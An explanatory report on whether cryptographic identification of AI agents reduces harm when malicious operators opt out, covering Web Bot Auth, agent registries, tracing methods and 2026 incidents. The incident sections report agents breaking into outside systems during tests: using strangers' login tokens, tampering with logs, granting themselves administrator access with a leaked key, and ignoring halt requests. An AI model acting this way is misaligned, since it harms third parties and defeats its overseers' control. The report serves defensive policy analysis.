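# Does identifying compliant AI agents reduce harm when bad actors opt out?

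## What is an identified tier of AI agents, and who stays outside it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents send a growing share of the requests that websites receive, and several companies and standards bodies are building ways for an agent to prove who built it or who runs it. Supporters hope these schemes will reduce fraud, unwanted scraping, break-ins and other abuse, but people who mean harm can decline to take part. Whether identification still reduces total harm when the worst actors stay out depends on incentives and on how well websites detect abuse. There is little direct evidence on agents, so much of the argument relies on older systems that separate known parties from unknown ones, such as those used in airport screening, email, telephone calls and web certificates.

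An agent can have a provider, an operator and a user, and one party may fill more than one of these roles. The provider is the company that serves the model or the agent product. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of ChatGPT agent. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a given agent and is responsible for it. This may be the provider, a business that builds a booking assistant on another company's model, or a private person with a spare computer. The user is whoever gives the agent its instructions, and is often the operator too. These terms are not used consistently in the field. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, uses "Operator" for the firm that runs a personal agent as a managed service, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). In this report's terms, that firm is also the provider.

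Where the software runs also matters. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers reach it through an account that the provider can suspend. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and, with the necessary hardware, run without an account. A self-hosted agent's software runs on machines its operator owns or rents, but it may still call a hosted model. For example, OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, can run on a laptop and send every hard question to a commercial model.

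A credential is data, usually a cryptographic signature, that lets a website check a claim about an agent. The identified tier consists of the agents that present a valid credential and that websites treat differently because of it. All other agent traffic, honest or malicious, is the unidentified remainder. Two rates measure how well a scheme separates honest traffic from malicious traffic. The participation rate, *s*, is the share of honest agent traffic in the identified tier. The infiltration rate, *q*, is the share of malicious agent traffic in that tier. A perfect scheme would have *s* at 1 and *q* at 0.

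### How Web Bot Auth works

The best-developed scheme for ordinary websites is Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core technical standards. Websites have long recognised bots by their IP addresses and by the user-agent string, a line of text naming the program. But anyone can send a false user-agent string, and identifying a bot by its IP address ties its identity to the network it uses. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page gives these limits as the reason for a cryptographic method.

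Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) specify the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The agent's provider keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a standard location on its own domain. When the agent requests a web page, its software signs parts of the request with the private key. It then attaches the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and a Signature-Agent header that gives the directory's domain.

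According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the website's server fetches the public key, keeps a copy for as long as the directory's caching instructions allow, and uses it to check the signature. Only a holder of the private key could have produced a signature that passes. If checking first would delay the response too much, the site may answer the request and check the signature afterwards, before it expires. Any penalty then applies to that caller's later requests.

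The site then applies its own policy and may admit the agent, limit it, keep it off certain pages or block it. A valid signature identifies a request as a bot's but gives it no right of entry. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced a separate category of "signed agents" so that Cloudflare's customers could write rules for these agents as a group. Cloudflare's own remote browser signs its requests and always receives a bot score of 1, the value Cloudflare gives to traffic it is sure is automated.

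### What a signature proves

The check shows that the request came from someone who holds the private key for the named domain. A scraper can therefore no longer pose as Google's agent to a site that requires the signature, and the agent's reputation no longer suffers for what the scraper does.

A signature does not establish who the user is, whether the user consented to a purchase, or what the user intends. The IETF charter excludes from its scope authenticating end users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intents, and tracking bots' reputations. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* also distinguishes verifying an agent's provider from verifying that its user authorised an action. Yet Browserbase, which supplies remote browsers to AI companies, has written that Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers'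 agents. A signature cannot do that, and a site owner who believes the claim may drop checks that the site still needs.

Usually the provider or the firm that supplies the browser does the signing, and it signs for all its customers alike. A fraudster with an ordinary account at a provider that signs everything is therefore in the identified tier without having applied to join it, and has to choose another agent to opt out. Fraudsters can infiltrate the tier this way without forging keys, and how often they do depends on how well providers police their customers.

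The charter also says the working group will not produce ways to distinguish non-participating bots from clients that are not bots. An unsigned request may come from a malicious agent, an honest agent or a person with a laptop, and Web Bot Auth does not let the site tell which. A site owner needs separate detection tools to find unidentified agents. Seon, a fraud prevention firm, offers one that names 17 agents. Biometric Update reports that the tool can also identify agents that do not declare themselves, but gives no error rate.

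### Proposals that identify more than the signer

Before signing reached the web, *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and co-authors, 2024) proposed a richer identifier, with a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session. People who deal with the instance could use the ID to look up information about it, such as whether it holds a safety certification or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Web Bot Auth in its basic form identifies a company or a product rather than an instance.

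Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a design that instead aims to connect an agent's actions to a legal person. It came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026 with 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies and regulators. An agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, registers the agent with a third-party registry and receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by, but an injured party can ask the registry to trace it.

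The registry may also hold an "agent profile" with the underlying model and its evaluations, the principal's identity, and the scope of what the agent may do. Depending on what is at stake, a counterparty can ignore all this, confirm only that an identifier exists, or query particular fields. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts in escrow and release them only through due process. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more at riskier points, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. They also note that agents, unlike people, can be cloned, forked and merged by their operators, so a registry has to record which agents each one came from as well as its identity.

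Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID proof-of-human credential, set out the Trusted Agent Delegation framework on 5 November 2026 in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*. In its central example, retold in Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. A bank notices that one client is using her to guess passwords, but it can see only Ezra, so all it can do is ban her, which also locks out the other three. Websites face the same problem with hosted agents, each of which acts for far more than four clients. The framework defines four levels of user identification, and a site can demand a higher level for a riskier action.

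| Level | What the site receives about the user | What the site can act against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | The agent as a whole |
| Session | A link between the requests of one session and one agent instance | That session |
| Account | A stable identifier, from the operator or a third party, that connects a user's sessions | One user of a shared agent |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | One person, across services |

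Besides identifying agents, the plan requires an agent's operator to act against users whom sites report for abuse, much as email companies act on spam reports. Cloudflare intends to require evidence of such controls before it grants verified status. Cloudflare customers with early access can already write a firewall rule against one user's hashed ID, a scrambled code for that account, without affecting the agent's other users.

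The lower levels require sites to trust the operator, because an operator that issues its own session and account identifiers can give an abusive user a new one, and the site would have trouble noticing. The unique level prevents this but reduces privacy, since services can use an identifier that stays the same everywhere to connect a person's activity across sites. One of the framework's two sponsors also sells a credential that meets this requirement.

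### How far signing has spread

The standard is unfinished. The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025 and set April 2026 as the target for sending the main specifications to its steering group, which approves standards. The protocol draft became a working group document only on 1 September 2026, four months after the target, according to the IETF's document history. It was still an Internet-Draft on that date, as the status page for Meunier and Major shows.

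Google published its guide to Web Bot Auth on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. It calls its own use of the protocol experimental and is testing it with some of the AI agents on its infrastructure. Some of Google's user agents don't sign their requests, and the others sign only a portion of them. Google therefore advises site owners to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS (a lookup of the domain name behind an address) and user-agent strings.

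Cloudflare's first cohort of signed agents, in August 2025, consisted of ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose. Goose is an open-source tool from the payments company Block, designed to run locally, so self-hosting does not by itself exclude an agent from the identified tier. By November 2026 Cloudflare's directory had passed 800 entries and was receiving around 50 applications a week, Biometric Update reports. The number of entries is a poor measure of how many agents sign, because the directory covers known bots and agents of every kind. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* explains that the directory's current form, BotBase, can also track badly behaved ones.

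These figures aren't enough to calculate *s*, which requires the volume of honest agent traffic and the part of it that carries a valid credential. The public numbers measure neither. Hadfield and colleagues cite Cloudflare for the claims that bots produce more than half of internet traffic and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700%. The first figure includes search crawlers and all other bots, and the second is a growth rate with no base. Rijo points out that Cloudflare's November post, which predicts that agents may soon overtake human browsing, gives no figure for current agent traffic. It is safest to assume that *s* is well below 1, since even a company that helps write the standard signs only some of its requests.

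### Who is in the unidentified remainder

Participation is too low to treat every unidentified agent as suspicious. At least four groups send agent traffic without a credential, and they would respond differently to pressure.

**Operators who hide** could obtain a credential, or use an agent that has one, but choose not to because they do not want anyone to trace or block them. Many are commodity abusers, who make many cheap attempts with a small expected gain from each, for example by using bots to test stolen card numbers. A few are sophisticated attackers, with the skill, money and patience to pursue valuable targets. But some people who hide mean no harm. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says that many sites, including Amazon and banks such as JPMorgan Chase, have locked agents out. A customer who wants an agent to reorder cat food from such a shop has a reason to prefer one that passes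 for a person. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's framework, expects users to turn to an agent that ignores the rules if identified agents get too little access.

**Some operators stay outside because they cannot afford or qualify for a recognised credential.** Signing takes little more than a domain name and a key, but recognition is harder to get. A site owner has no reason to favour an unknown key, so operators seek a place on a list that site owners trust, and whoever keeps the list sets the conditions. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the Web Bot Auth protocol but objects to Cloudflare's verification programme as centralised and curated. A hobbyist or a small firm may fail to meet such conditions even if all their traffic is honest.

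**Those who value anonymity.** An operator may accept limits on an agent's behaviour but object to naming itself on every page the agent visits. For example, a researcher checking whether a shop quotes different prices to different customers may object because a shop that recognises the agent can show it a special price. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a credential for such operators. The operator registers with an "anchor", which vets applicants against its policy and issues an endorsement. At a new site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof to show cryptographically that it holds a valid endorsement, without revealing which one. The proof also shows that the bot has not already used the endorsement there during the current time window. The bot then receives a credential that allows a set amount of use.

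The site can therefore cap what each bot takes and refuse everyone a particular anchor endorses, but it cannot use the credential to single out one bot or link its visits. Such a bot would still belong to the identified tier, though its credential keeps it anonymous, because it presents a valid credential and gets different treatment for it. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that unlinkable visits make patterns of abuse such as credential stuffing, the bulk testing of stolen passwords, harder to detect, and that one bot can collect many credentials where registration is cheap. They also warn that the design has not yet had significant security analysis.

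**Operators who have not adopted signing yet** fall into the unidentified remainder. Some have never heard of Web Bot Auth, and others are waiting for a finished standard. Even Google, which helped to write the protocol, does not sign every request from its own agent, according to its advice to site owners. A site that blocked all unsigned agents today would therefore block some of Google's. None of the sources that the IETF, Google and Cloudflare cite on their pages about signing measures the four groups, but the early state of adoption suggests that late adopters send most of the honest traffic in the remainder. If so, the composition of the remainder will change quickly as large providers start signing, even if attackers do nothing differently.

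### Voluntary schemes, conditional access and legal mandates

How many of these operators eventually join depends on what happens to those who do not. In a purely voluntary scheme, operators face no consequences for staying out. They sign because they want protection from impersonation or hope for better treatment later. Google's experiment is close to this. A site that follows Google's advice falls back on the IP address when a request is unsigned, so a genuine Google agent loses nothing by not signing.

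Under conditional access, a website restricts agents that lack a credential. It might refuse them entirely, slow them down, or block them only from its payment page. Such a scheme can be formally voluntary. According to Verdict's *Cloudflare launches identity and payment tools for AI agent activity*, cloudflare.pay, Cloudflare's naming system for agents that make payments, is optional for agents and businesses, but a business may reject agents that do not identify themselves. An agent that needs to buy from a business that does this has to identify itself. Large networks also have more power than small sites to set such conditions. Rescorla and Barnes expect that bots would not bother to authenticate at a small site that demanded its own credential, whereas a large network serving many sites could make registration worthwhile for operators.

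A legal mandate would require operators or providers to identify their agents whether or not any website asks. None of the schemes described above is a legal mandate. Web Bot Auth is a voluntary technical standard, and Hadfield and colleagues stress that their registry could begin with industry adoption and needs no new legislation. A mandate would be much harder to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines under a false name than against companies with an address and assets, which include the large providers.

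Conditional access makes entry to a service depend on identification, so refusing to identify an agent has a consequence even if no court or regulator finds the person responsible. This gives late adopters a reason to move sooner. A person who hides has to give up the protected service, get a credential under false pretences, or disguise the agent as a human visitor. The disguise remains an option as long as sites admit people without asking who they are.

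## What does the objection that identity only sorts cooperators claim?

Critics of agent identity mainly object that a voluntary scheme enrolls the operators who meant to behave anyway and misses the ones its designers were worried about. Someone whose plan depends on staying untraceable has a strong reason to avoid a credential.

*Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the objection to whoever issues the identity. Recent proposals, from signed agent cards (files that describe an agent) to registries with many stakeholders, all assume an issuer willing to cooperate. The paper calls this assumption a safety vulnerability and names four cases where it fails: open-source models with no provider, labs that cooperate only in part, providers that want to evade attribution, and jurisdictions that regulators cannot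 reach. Because attribution, liability, audit and deterrence all depend on identity, the paper concludes that they fail when people need them most.

*The Disclosure Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about labels on social networks. Its author, Astral, is a self-declared AI agent that carries an "ai-agent" label and names its operator in its profile. Astral argues that operators who care about transparency label their agents, while spam rings and state influence campaigns do not, because their purpose is to pass as human. Self-declaration therefore works best on the agents that least need to be identified. A Web Bot Auth signature is harder to fake than such a label, but the objection still applies because an attacker can avoid having to forge one by claiming no identity.

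Neither source recommends abandoning identity. The ICML paper argues that designers should treat resistance to adversaries as a basic requirement, and Astral considers labels useful as one signal among several, with behavioural detection as the main defence. Concluding that identity schemes do nothing to reduce harm would require several more steps of argument.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in full, the argument for that claim runs as follows:

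1. People who mean harm can opt out of the scheme.
2. They will opt out.
3. They cause most of the harm.
4. The scheme affects only the agents inside it.
5. So the scheme does not reduce harm.

The conclusion that an identification scheme achieves nothing is too strong, even when every premise is true. If bad actors cause most of the harm, a scheme might still reduce the rest. The conclusion would follow only if bad actors caused all the harm, or if identification did nothing about the harm that honest operators' agents cause.

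Only evidence can show whether bad actors actually opt out and how much of the harm they cause. How websites use the credential largely determines whether bad actors can opt out and whether a scheme affects anyone outside it.

### Can attackers opt out, and do they?

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, describe a user who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several providers, and each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone service, which records it with every call. When victims complain, the police trace the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the scammer could choose a provider that issues no IDs, or run the agents privately. They reply that the telephone service could require an ID before it connects an agent.

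Under that rule, the scammer can still opt out of the scheme, but can't make calls after doing so. The premise that bad actors can opt out is therefore ambiguous. Almost anyone can decline a credential, but the objection holds only if attackers can decline it and still reach their victims. They can if the service connects human callers without an ID and can't tell an agent from a human.

The ICML paper's four cases are strong reasons not to rely on a legal mandate or an issuer's good faith, but they count for less against a rule that a website enforces itself. An open-source model has no provider to vouch for it or suspend its operator's account, but the operator can still sign requests, as the locally run tool Goose shows. A provider that wants to evade attribution may infiltrate the system instead of opting out, by signing every request and vouching for customers it knows to be abusive.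 Sites would then have to distrust its key. A foreign jurisdiction can protect an attacker from a court, but a shop can refuse an unsigned request from any country. When a lab cooperates only in part, its credentials give sites incomplete information.

An agent that declines a credential can still sometimes be traced. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that has never registered anywhere, if it calls a hosted model. An authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in material the agent will read, such as an odd reference code in a support message. The investigator then asks the model's provider to search its logs from a narrow time window for the canary, and a match leads to an account. Attackers can filter out or paraphrase strange codes, so against them the investigator uses features the agent can't remove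 without doing its task worse, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call.

In tests, detection with codes was near-perfect when operators did not try to evade it, and the task-based signals still worked when attackers rewrote the content. But the method requires an honest provider and an opportunity to show the agent content, and it cannot trace a model that runs on the attacker's own machines.

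Some attackers may not opt out. In well-documented cases, attackers have accepted some exposure in exchange for a better model. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. In both cases, a provider's logs tied the model calls to an account. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a victim cannot check an attacker's provider account as a credential, and we can learn little about attackers who avoided hosted models from cases that come to light through providers.

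Other attackers might join the identified tier on purpose. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how, under existing designs, a malicious actor could register a valid identifier, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap the agent's model for a malicious one. *Governance by Design* (2026) points out that holding an agent's principal responsible works only if the principal is honest. Against a malicious principal, the paper relies mainly on revoking membership, confiscating deposits and linking identities so that an expelled member can't return under a new name. The premise that bad actors will opt out is therefore wrong for some of them, but this doesn't strengthen the case for identification, since an attacker with a good reputation may do more damage than one with none.

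The claim that bad actors cause most of the harm also needs evidence. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three prominent incidents, two involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and one involving a hacking group. Three cases are far too few to estimate a proportion.

### Does a scheme affect anyone outside it?

In a purely voluntary scheme, unsigned requests go through the same filters as before, so an attacker who never signs has the same chance of success. The scheme hurts only those non-signers who used to impersonate a known agent that now signs. For all other non-signers, the premise that a scheme affects only its members is true.

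Some current advice would produce this result. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, an unofficial guide to the protocol, recommends that site owners apply their own policy to verified identifiers and keep their existing defaults for unsigned traffic. This makes sense while most honest agents don't sign, but if the existing defaults are lenient, attackers lose nothing by staying unsigned.

An ID scheme can affect agents without IDs only if lacking one has some consequence, as it does under conditional access. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that payment services could admit agents without IDs but limit how many requests they make, and that services could require visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, to show an ID or accept restricted service. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose separate channels for agent traffic.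 A site could attract agents to its channel with looser rate limits than people get, require an ID there, and close the channel during an emergency without shutting out human visitors. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that the channel would miss incidents if few agents used it.

Even the modest hope that identification reduces noise for defenders depends on unsigned agents getting closer checks than before. A security team that no longer has to examine signed requests saves time, but it catches more attackers only if it spends that time on unsigned requests or tightens its filters for them.

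Some designers of cooperative schemes acknowledge that their tools can't stop malicious agents. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) studies signals that a system's owner can use to ask an agent to keep out or to halt. Its threat model excludes malicious agents because a client with valid credentials can ignore the signal. To stop such a client, the owner has to end its process, revoke its credentials or cut its network connection. The experiments also found that even a compliant agent can disregard a request to halt because it is trying to finish its task.

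### Three conclusions that need separate arguments

People who raise the objection may mean that a scheme identifies no attackers, that it prevents no harm, or that it makes things worse. The selection argument strongly supports only the first claim.

A scheme can prevent harm without identifying the attacker. If a telephone service refuses to connect any agent without an ID, and a scammer has no other way to place calls, the calls don't happen, even though nobody learns who the scammer is. Identification can also come too late to prevent harm, as when the police name a scammer after the victims have lost their money.

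A critic who claims that a scheme prevents no harm has to show that it neither hinders attackers outside the tier nor helps anyone stop harmful agents inside it. A critic who claims that it makes things worse also has to explain how. Astral's explanation is that once honest agents carry labels, people start to assume that an unlabelled account is human. That could happen even if labels did some good elsewhere, so the size of each effect matters.

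A scheme's purpose also matters, because a scheme meant only to identify attackers fails if it identifies none. The purpose of Web Bot Auth was still under discussion in April 2026, when Nottingham wrote *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026) to inform the debate about the IETF working group's scope and intent.

### An account of gains and losses

A scheme reduces harm if less harm occurs with it than would occur without it, counted across everyone it affects. In an invented example, attackers' agents make 1,000 attempts a month to defraud an online shop, none of them with a credential. The shop's checks stop 600, and each of the other 400 costs someone $100. The shop then starts asking agents for a credential and checks those without one more closely. Attackers abandon 100 attempts, 40 of which would have succeeded. The checks now stop 630 of the remaining 900, instead of the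 540 they would have stopped before.

| Entry | What it counts in the example | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain: harm prevented among identified agents | Faults that the shop and the operator stop sooner | $1,000 |
| Gain: extra attacks caught outside the tier | 90 more frauds stopped | $9,000 |
| Gain: attacks never attempted | 40 frauds that would have succeeded | $4,000 |
| Loss: harm displaced | Half of those 130 frauds succeed at other shops | $6,500 |
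| Loss: harm let through | 30 new frauds by agents with a credential, which the shop trusts too much | $3,000 |
| Loss: honest operators shut out | Value of purchases that honest agents can't complete | $2,500 |

The gains are $14,000 and the losses are $12,000, so the scheme reduces total harm by $2,000 a month, even though the shop has not identified any attacker outside the tier. If 70% rather than half of the 130 frauds succeeded elsewhere, displaced harm would rise to $9,100 and the scheme would increase total harm by $600 a month. The shop might not notice, because the displaced fraud appears in other shops' accounts.

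Identifying compliant agents can reduce harm even if it catches no one who hides. Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe a recommendation agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block an agent that has no ID, but the agent then moves to the next forum. If the agent has an ID, the forums can report it to its provider, which can shut it down after seeing several complaints about the same agent. Identification won't prevent the first mistake. As *AI Identity* (2026) notes, an agent given the same prompt can act differently between runs, so a site that knows who runs an agent still can't be sure what it will do.

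Harm can still occur when attackers obtain credentials or when genuine credentials are trusted too much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) found that AI agents themselves can place too much trust in a displayed identity. It tested one model in several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Proving that the identities were genuine increased the study's measure of final harm in every harness, because the agents already relied too heavily on identity and the proof made it more credible. Hiding the identities improved results in 20 of 24 combinations of harness and vulnerability measure. A shop's fraud team may respond differently to a verified name than these AI agents did.

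A service that demands credentials hurts honest operators who can't easily get them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could lose access to services or have to move to a commercial provider. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing the certificates that websites use for secure connections. Cheap, automatic credentials would exclude fewer honest operators, but attackers could get them just as easily unless the issuer checked more than control of a key.

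How strictly a site treats agents without a credential affects most of these entries. If it treats them as it did before, it catches and deters almost no additional attackers, displaces little abuse and shuts out no honest operators. It can still deal faster with faults among identified agents, at the risk of infiltration and misplaced trust. If it treats agents without a credential more strictly, it may catch or deter more attackers, but it also gives attackers more reason to go elsewhere and turns away more agents run by honest operators.

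## How much harm comes from agents whose operators would comply?

Some harm comes from agents whose operators might accept a credential, though the objection to agent identity assumes that people who would refuse one cause most of it. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that agents running on their models had reached outsiders' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Google already sign some of their agents' requests. The companies did not intend the break-ins, most of which happened during tests of hacking skill, which AI companies run with some of their usual safeguards turned off.

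### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while looking for the answers. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In updates to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that they had used four accounts on four other services.

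Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, but it could not tell whose agents were responsible. When it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. (The timeline that Willison (2026) drew from a company talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* puts this contact on 16 July.)

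On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network started an internal investigation. Staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, along with an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Eleven days after the first recorded action, and four days after Hugging Face's public notice, the two companies realised they had been investigating the same incident.

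OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet where OpenAI had forbidden it. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents in a test were misusing an internal service, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July and describes attempts to tamper with logs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes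 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only those seven days. The public account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The website is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal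 information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia 29 days after that, on 10 September. The company attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

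Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach, Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's agents may also have visited three other Australian agencies, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

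OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models for AI companies. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

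At one organisation, Claude extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, it published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry's automatic checks removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. At the third organisation, it broke into an application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and three days later Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

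Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Irregular told the AI companies about its configuration problem in late July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need for an announcement because it believed its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped by itself. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said the company had made sure the three victims knew, as quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

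Much less is public about Meta. ETV Bharat lists it among the companies with an incident linked to Irregular, and reports Meta's position that its model neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. The report does not name a victim or give the dates when the incident occurred or was traced.

| Incident | Victims | Time until someone linked it to the AI company | Who made the link | Time from link to notice |
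|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face and holders of accounts on four other services | 11 days | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence | Same day for Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, June | Services Australia | At most 54 days | OpenAI | About 29 days |
| Anthropic, from April | Three organisations | Up to about three months | Anthropic | Three days for those it could reach |
| Google, May | Three companies | Possibly until late July | Irregular or Google | No public date |

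Among these victims, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed an intruder it could not identify, which is the problem an agent credential is meant to solve. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not know they had anything to trace. In their cases the delay was in detection, and the operator searched for the victim.

### What a credential would have changed

A credential helps most when an agent misbehaves on a route that its operator has approved, because software on that route can sign every request. OpenAI's report describes two such cases from before the July intrusion. On 13 May, an agent that was allowed to use the internet through an OpenAI-controlled gateway searched Hugging Face for a missing file and used an unrelated user's login token. On 26 May, other agents went through the same gateway and used six such tokens to create a repository on the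 site.

If the gateway had signed its traffic, Hugging Face could have seen that requests using strangers' tokens came from OpenAI and complained more than six weeks before the July break-in. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to that break-in. Even so, an outside complaint might have reached senior staff, who, according to OpenAI, didn't grasp the significance of what lower-level responders had seen.

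The Medicare agent probably also had permission to use the web, since its job was to look up statistics. A signature would have put OpenAI's name in the portal's logs in June. Nobody was checking those logs for an intruder, so the name would not have raised an alarm. It would have been more useful in September, when Services Australia could have found every request OpenAI had signed and compared them with the company's account. The three other agencies could have run the same search without waiting for OpenAI to finish its review.

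A credential would have done very little in the July intrusion. The agents left their test environment by a route OpenAI had not approved, then worked through other companies' services and other people's accounts, and nothing along the way would have added OpenAI's signature. Hugging Face could have caught them with a rule against unsigned agents only if it could also tell that software was using its customers' accounts.

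During the same incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key from one of the company's internal services and used it to give themselves administrator access. An operator who leaves a Web Bot Auth key where an agent can read it runs a similar risk, because a website can check only that the sender holds the key.

The incidents at Irregular raise the question of whom a credential should name. A provider's signature would have pointed to Anthropic or Google, although the open connection was in Irregular's environment. The provider was further removed in a separate case that Anthropic mentions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic was the provider, but the institute ran the test and was best placed to stop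 it. A victim who knew only the provider's name would have needed Anthropic to pass the complaint on.

Notification would have improved less than tracing. A directory of agents helps a victim contact an operator, but OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble contacting the victims. OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox, and one organisation did not respond to Anthropic in the first three days. To get quick warnings from operators, websites would have to publish a security contact address that someone monitors.

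### Revocation

Tracing reduces harm only if someone then stops the agent. A website can refuse requests signed with the operator's key, whoever maintains a list of trusted operators can remove the operator, or the operator can shut the agent down. Refusing the key is the quickest step a site can take on its own, but it would also block OpenAI's innocent customers unless the credential identified the specific session or agent.

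But refusing one culprit would have achieved little, because 1,200 agents were sharing what they learned. OpenAI had to stop the whole test and then find every running version of the model. It began disabling the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the machines. Hugging Face could only close the holes in its own systems and cancel the stolen login details, which contained the intrusion there but left the agents running.

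### When an ordinary user's agent goes wrong

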